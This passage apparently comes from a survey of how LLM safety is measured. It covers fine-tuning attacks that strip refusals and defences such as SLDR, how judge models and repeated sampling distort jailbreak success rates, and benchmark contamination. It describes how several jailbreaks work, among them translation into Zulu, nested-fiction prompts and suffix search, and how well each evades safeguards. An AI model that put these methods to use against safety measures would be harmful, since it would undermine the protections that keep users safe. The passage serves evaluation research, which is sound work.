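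Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 1.60% of BeaverTails questions after fine-tuning on a clean sentiment-classification task, and to 11.40% when harmful examples were mixed into the training data. The SLDR defence lowered the 11.40% rate to 0% with no loss of accuracy on the task. Even when every training example was harmful, it reduced the rate from 36.70% to 0.20%.

These are large improvements, but SLDR restores refusals after fine-tuning has removed them, which is easier than making them last. Guo and colleagues showed this when they brought refusals back with just ten safety examples. SLDR also depends on the company running the model to use the add-on, since anyone with the weights could run the model without it.

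### One dataset in three roles

Researchers often use BeaverTails for the examples that train a defence, the examples that attack it and the questions that test it. The main experiments for SafeGrad and SLDR took all three from BeaverTails or an enriched version of it. *Beyond Average Safety* (September 2026), a paper on limiting the chance of unsafe behaviour, also takes its harmful training examples from BeaverTails.

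This reuse can make a defence look more effective than it is. If the safety examples and attack examples ask similar questions, the defence in effect trains on the attack's questions. The similarity should also make the conflict between safe and harmful answers unusually easy for BDS to detect. If the test questions are similar too, a model can score well by recognising the short, direct questions typical of BeaverTails, without learning to refuse harmful requests more generally.

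The problem remains even when the training and test sets are kept separate. The larger release of BeaverTails has about six answers per question, so two sets with no question-answer pair in common can still share questions unless the researchers split the data by question. Even test questions that don't appear in the training set would have come from the same red-team conversations and followed the same selection rules.

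Using the same dataset for the attack and the test can also exaggerate the attack's effect. A model fine-tuned on harmful answers to BeaverTails questions may give more harmful answers on a BeaverTails test than on other tests, which would make an undefended model look worse and the defence's improvement look larger.

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest check by keeping the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and testing the models on three other collections of harmful requests. One-shot FT is an earlier repair method that briefly retrains the model on safety data.

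| Share of harmful answers after the attack | BeaverTails | DirectHarm4 | HarmBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11.40% | 15.75% | 12.50% | 11.03% |
| BDS | 1.60% | 10.25% | 11.00% | 8.28% |
| One-shot FT | 3.90% | 22.50% | 17.50% | 15.52% |
| SLDR | 0.00% | 1.75% | 1.50% | 1.03% |

BDS removed 86% of the harmful answers on BeaverTails but only 12% on HarmBench, where the reduction was small enough to be chance. One-shot FT looked useful on BeaverTails but did worse than no defence on the other three tests. The undefended model scored fairly similarly on all four tests, so harder questions alone can't explain these differences between tests. SLDR kept most of its benefit on the other tests, but its developers ran the comparison and chose the versions of the rival methods.

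TokenBuncher's main results also come from tests outside BeaverTails, but its safety data and attack data both came from that dataset. When Feng and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-7B with data unlike the defence's training data, the share of harmful responses rose to 13.50% on HarmBench and 14.06% on StrongREJECT. Both figures are higher than the original model's before any attack, but far below those of the undefended model after the standard attack. Testing outside BeaverTails did not reveal this weakness until the attack data changed too.

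SLDR removed nearly all the harm that fine-tuning caused on four collections of plain requests, but it did little against jailbreaks. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in Zulu, 61.53% of its answers were harmful with SLDR, compared with 66.82% without a defence. With jailbreak prompts that people had written and shared online, the figures were 15.53% and 18.24%.

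## How judges and repeated attempts change the measured gap

An attack success rate depends on how the answers are judged and how many tries the attacker gets. Changing either can widen or narrow the gap between static and adversarial results, even when the model stays the same. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the results with three judges. Under a keyword rule, the attacks' average success rate was 56 percentage points higher than that of plain requests. Under each of the other two judges, the difference was about 19 points.

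### Six judges on the same answers

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges on the same set of human-labelled answers. HarmBench's judge is a fine-tuned classifier. The other five prompt a general language model, and Mu ran them all on the same Qwen model, so differences between them would come from the method. JailbreakBench's judge gives a single overall verdict, and JailbreakRadar's checks three criteria. StrongREJECT's looks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, while JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of an answer before judging them.

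The first dataset, JailbreakQR, has 400 answers from four models under five attacks. The second, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks and leaves out refusals, which are easy to judge. People judged 73 of these answers to be successful jailbreaks.

JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT agreed on 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench slightly less often. JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar agreed noticeably less often on both datasets. The judges came in broadly the same order on both. Mu didn't re-rank any attacks or target models, however, so the study can't show whether a different judge would reverse a comparison between two safety-trained models.

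Total ASR can look accurate even when a judge makes many mistakes. JailbreakBench's published scores on JailMeter-Eva imply that it missed 18 successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 30 failures. Because these errors partly cancelled each other out, its ASR would be 25.8%, close to the human figure of 22.1%.

The JADES and JailMeter teams each built one of the two datasets, so each judge may share assumptions with its own team's labels. JADES also did best on the other team's data, which makes its result more convincing. The labels don't mean quite the same thing, since Mu counted partly successful answers in JailbreakQR as successes, while JailMeter-Eva requires a complete answer.

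### Agreeing to a request and fulfilling it

A model can agree to a harmful request and then write something useless. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, count a jailbreak as successful only if the answer understands the harmful request and fulfils it completely. Their judge splits the answer into chunks and extracts the relevant ones. It then scores the extract for relevance and conciseness, and keeps revising it while this score improves:

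$$Q = s_{\text{relevance}} - \beta\,(1 - s_{\text{conciseness}})$$

When β is 0.5, an extract with relevance 0.9 and conciseness 0.6 scores 0.7. The final verdict uses only the extract, so role-play, disclaimers and other padding have less influence. On JailMeter-Eva, the final judging step agreed with people 87.88% of the time on its own and 97.27% of the time with extraction and revision.

The same test included judges from earlier jailbreak research. The ASRs in the table follow from each judge's published precision and recall.

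| Judge | Agreement with people | ASR on JailMeter-Eva |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | 22.1% |
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 22.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | About 8% |
| HarmBench, prompted version | 79.7% | 33.9% |
| Keyword filter, then Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 92.4% |

The Llama Guard judge found no successful jailbreaks, yet its verdicts matched human judgments more than three-quarters of the time because most attacks had failed. JailbreakRadar caught 72 of the 73 successes but also labeled about nine in ten failed attacks as successes. Huang and colleagues attribute these errors to its tendency to count an agreeable answer as a success.

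StrongREJECT shows how much the model applying a rubric matters. Its F1 score, which combines missed successes and false alarms, was 37.5% with GPT-4o mini in this test and 85.0% with the Qwen model in Mu's test on the same dataset. The two tests also used different temperature settings, but naming only the rubric clearly doesn't give readers enough information about a paper's judge.

JailMeter's strict criterion is better suited to studying how well attacks work than to testing safety, because it would count half the instructions for a weapon as a failed attack, even though they could still help someone. BeaverTails labels are much broader, so a study that used them for plain requests and JailMeter for attacks would understate the attacks' effect.

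### What judge errors do to a gap

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are truly harmful, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 15% of the safe ones. Among 2,000 answers, 100 are harmful and the judge catches 90. It also flags 285 of the 1,900 safe answers, for a total of 375. The measured ASR is 18.75%, almost four times the true rate, and about three-quarters of the flagged answers are safe. In general, if *h* is the true share of harmful answers, *t* the share of these that the judge catches and *f* the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, then

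$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{measured}} = t\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

If an attack raises the true rate from 5% to 45%, the rate measured by this judge rises from 18.75% to 48.75%. The measured gap is 30 points instead of the true 40, because a judge with constant error rates multiplies every gap by *t* − *f*, here 0.75. The share of a harmlessness gain that remains under attack is one gap divided by another, so this factor cancels out. A mediocre judge can therefore measure that share correctly, provided its error rates are the same for both models, with and without the attack.

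A judge often makes different errors on different systems, which can distort the measured gap between them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example of two systems that both answer harmfully half the time. A judge is 80% accurate on each, but it measures an attack success rate of 60% for the first and 46% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, but catches 76% of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones. They also cite a real case from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion's study of adaptive attacks, in which the judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer but rarely made that mistake with other models.

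Judge errors also vary with the attack. Suleymanov and colleagues had people label answers produced under nine attack methods, then scored the same answers with various judges. In their published figures, people found 40 of 100 answers harmful under GCG, the suffix search, and all 50 harmful under an adaptive attack. Llama Guard 4's labels would give an ASR of 54% for GCG and 50% for the adaptive attack, reversing their order. The two sets of answers came from Llama-2 models of different sizes, so the human rates aren't a fair comparison of the attacks, but the judge's errors still differ greatly between the sets.

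Human labels vary in reliability too. The annotators were unanimous on 93% of answers under the PAIR attack but only 64% under Puzzler, which hints at the request.

The three judges that Nguyen and colleagues used show what this does to the gap between static and adversarial results. They tested Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B on 50 AdvBench requests. One judge was a keyword rule and another a fine-tuned classifier. The third was Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's rubric, which gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer as

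$$z = \frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

where *s* and *c* are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and convincing it is. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and counts as a success, since it exceeds 0.5.

| Judge | Plain requests | Mean of eight attacks | Gap | Translation attack | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 12.7% | 68.3% | 55.7 points | 96.0% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 1.3% | 20.0% | 18.7 points | 62.7% | 0% |
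| Qwen3-30B with rubric | 8.0% | 26.8% | 18.8 points | 2.7% | 37.3% |

The translation attack translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It ranked first among the eight attacks under the keyword rule and last under the rubric. The researchers reviewed 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English. These answers contained no refusal phrase, so the keyword rule counted them as harmful.

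The keyword rule can also miss harm, since an answer may include a stock apology and still give instructions. Dai and colleagues found this kind of failure when they red-teamed their Beaver models. When an attack persuasively reworded 50 requests to Vicuna, the rubric judge counted all 50 as successes and the keyword rule counted 46. For the other four requests, every answer contained a refusal phrase, but the rubric judge rated at least one answer to each harmful.

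Without human labels, we can't tell which judge was right about DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fiction. The classifier may have missed harmful content inside stories, or the rubric judge may have rated harmless fiction as harmful. When an attack produced several answers, the judges also used different rules to pick one, so some of the disagreement comes from that step.

The models' overall order was the same under all three judges, with Vicuna the easiest to attack and Llama 2 the hardest. This is mildly reassuring for comparisons between models, but these three are very different and therefore easy to rank. One model may differ far less before and after preference training. When Wang and colleagues compared answer pairs for DPO, one model's ASR was 89% when judged by keywords and 3% when judged by GPT-4o, so the choice of judge could easily outweigh the effect of the training.

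### Fifty attempts at the same request

If one attempt succeeds 3% of the time, 50 independent attempts succeed at least once about 78% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{50} \approx 0.78$$

A study that allowed one attempt at each plain request and 50 at each attacked request could report that the rate of harmful answers rose from 3% to 78%, even if the attack had no effect. Repetition also changes the apparent benefit of safety training. Suppose training cuts the chance of a harmful answer from 30% to 3% per attempt. The gain is 27 points with one attempt but about 22 points with 50, because the untrained model then gives a harmful answer to almost every request and the trained model to 78%.

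The formula holds only if every request has the same chance of success. If the 3% came from three requests in 100 that always work and 97 that never do, 50 attempts at each would still give 3%. The effect of repeated attempts depends on how many requests have a small but real chance of succeeding. Chouldechova and colleagues measured this with Llama 2 chat models and 100 requests. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% at most sampling settings. But at higher temperatures, more requests moved from almost no chance to a small one, so the share that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose sharply.

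They applied the same reasoning to a published comparison on Llama 2-13B-Chat, in which a method called Generation Exploitation reached an ASR of 89% and GCG reached 31%. Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising one, while GCG got a single answer from its final suffix. The two rates measure different things, so they don't establish which method is stronger.

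In their own test, Llama 2-7B-Chat answered each unchanged request 50 times, and the judge counted at least one answer as harmful for 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 31% for one attempt and 88% for the best jailbreak. However, the two studies used different judges, and the temperature of 2.0 was very high. Many of the 160 requests also weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered.

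In a better test of repetition, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times without any attack, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With a single attempt, the ASR had been 0% by all three judges. After 100 attempts, it was 50% by the rubric judge, 80% by the classifier and 100% by keywords. One researcher put it at about 42% in an informal review. If every request were equally likely to succeed, a 0.7% chance per attempt would be enough to produce an ASR of 50%.

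Some of those successes may be incoherent text that the judge wrongly flagged, since false alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will flag at least one of 50 safe answers about 39.5% of the time. The judge in the earlier example, with a false-alarm rate of 15%, would count almost every request as broken after 50 attempts, however safe the model was. Checking a judge on single answers is therefore not enough when a study reports the best of many attempts.

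The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one attempt each, while an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 attempts each. When both were limited to five attempts, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

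### Familiar prompts and disputed labels

A static score can be too high if developers have trained on the benchmark or on very similar prompts. The clearest figures come from classifiers that screen requests, not from chat models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of these classifiers on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell 57.2 points, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for a classifier that scored only 56.2% on the public prompts.

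Overfitting to public benchmarks would produce this pattern, but the new prompts also differed from the public ones. Most presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research, while the public harmful prompts were often blunt, and the public set included many harmless conversations. Young, who wrote the new prompts for the study, acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. One printed example is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a good classifier might reasonably allow. The 57.2-point difference therefore reflects harder prompts and debatable labels, and possibly overfitting.

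The result still matters because researchers use some of these classifiers to score chat models' answers. The accuracy of WildGuard, a second judge in the disputed comparison between Safe RLHF and CS-RLHF, fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. Young tested it on requests, so its accuracy on unfamiliar answers could be better or worse.

Benchmark labels can also be wrong or follow a different standard from the judge's. Suleymanov and colleagues built CourtGuard, a system in which one language model argues that an answer breaks a written safety policy, another defends the answer, and a third gives the verdict. They also used it to check benchmark labels. On their BeaverTails sample, different versions of CourtGuard flagged only 57% to 74% of the answers labelled unsafe. BeaverTails defines harm very broadly, so some of these disagreements may come from its labels, and others may be CourtGuard's mistakes.

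The two corrected labels that Suleymanov and colleagues print in their main text come from another dataset, JailJudge, and were changed in the opposite direction, from safe to unsafe, so they aren't evidence that BeaverTails labels are wrong. In one example, a model recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. In the other, a model offers to write a fake news article to cause panic, but the printed excerpt contains no article. CourtGuard's policy forbids encouraging such an act, so the offer alone counts as unsafe. JailMeter would probably count it as a failed jailbreak, since the model hasn't fulfilled the request.

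### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair test of how much of safety training's benefit survives an attack starts with one set of requests that people agree are harmful. The attack should change only how someone asks for them. Writing new requests after the models finish training would reduce the risk that the models had already learned them.

The same judge, with the same underlying model, prompt and threshold, should score every answer. People should then check a sample from each model, with and without the attack, including answers that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. If the error rates differ, researchers can correct each ASR separately:

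$$h = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{measured}} - f}{t - f}$$

This correction turns the 18.75% in the earlier example back into 5%, but only with good estimates of *t* and *f*. If researchers estimated the 15% false-alarm rate from 100 safe answers, uncertainty in that rate alone could put the corrected figure anywhere from 0% to about 13%. When the static rate is low, researchers therefore need to check the judge on an especially large number of answers.

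A study should give plain requests as many attempts as the attack, at the same sampling settings. Reporting the attack success rate for both after 1, 10 and 50 attempts would show how much of it comes from repetition and how much from the attack. Even with equal attempts, the attack may use more compute by running other models or long gradient searches, so the study should report that compute separately.

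The attacker's access should also stay the same, whether it is to single prompts, conversations, the start of an answer or the weights. Researchers should run the same tests on the model from before safety training. For an adaptive attack, they have to repeat the search on that earlier model, because reusing prompts fitted to the trained model could make the earlier one look safer than it is and the surviving gain look smaller.
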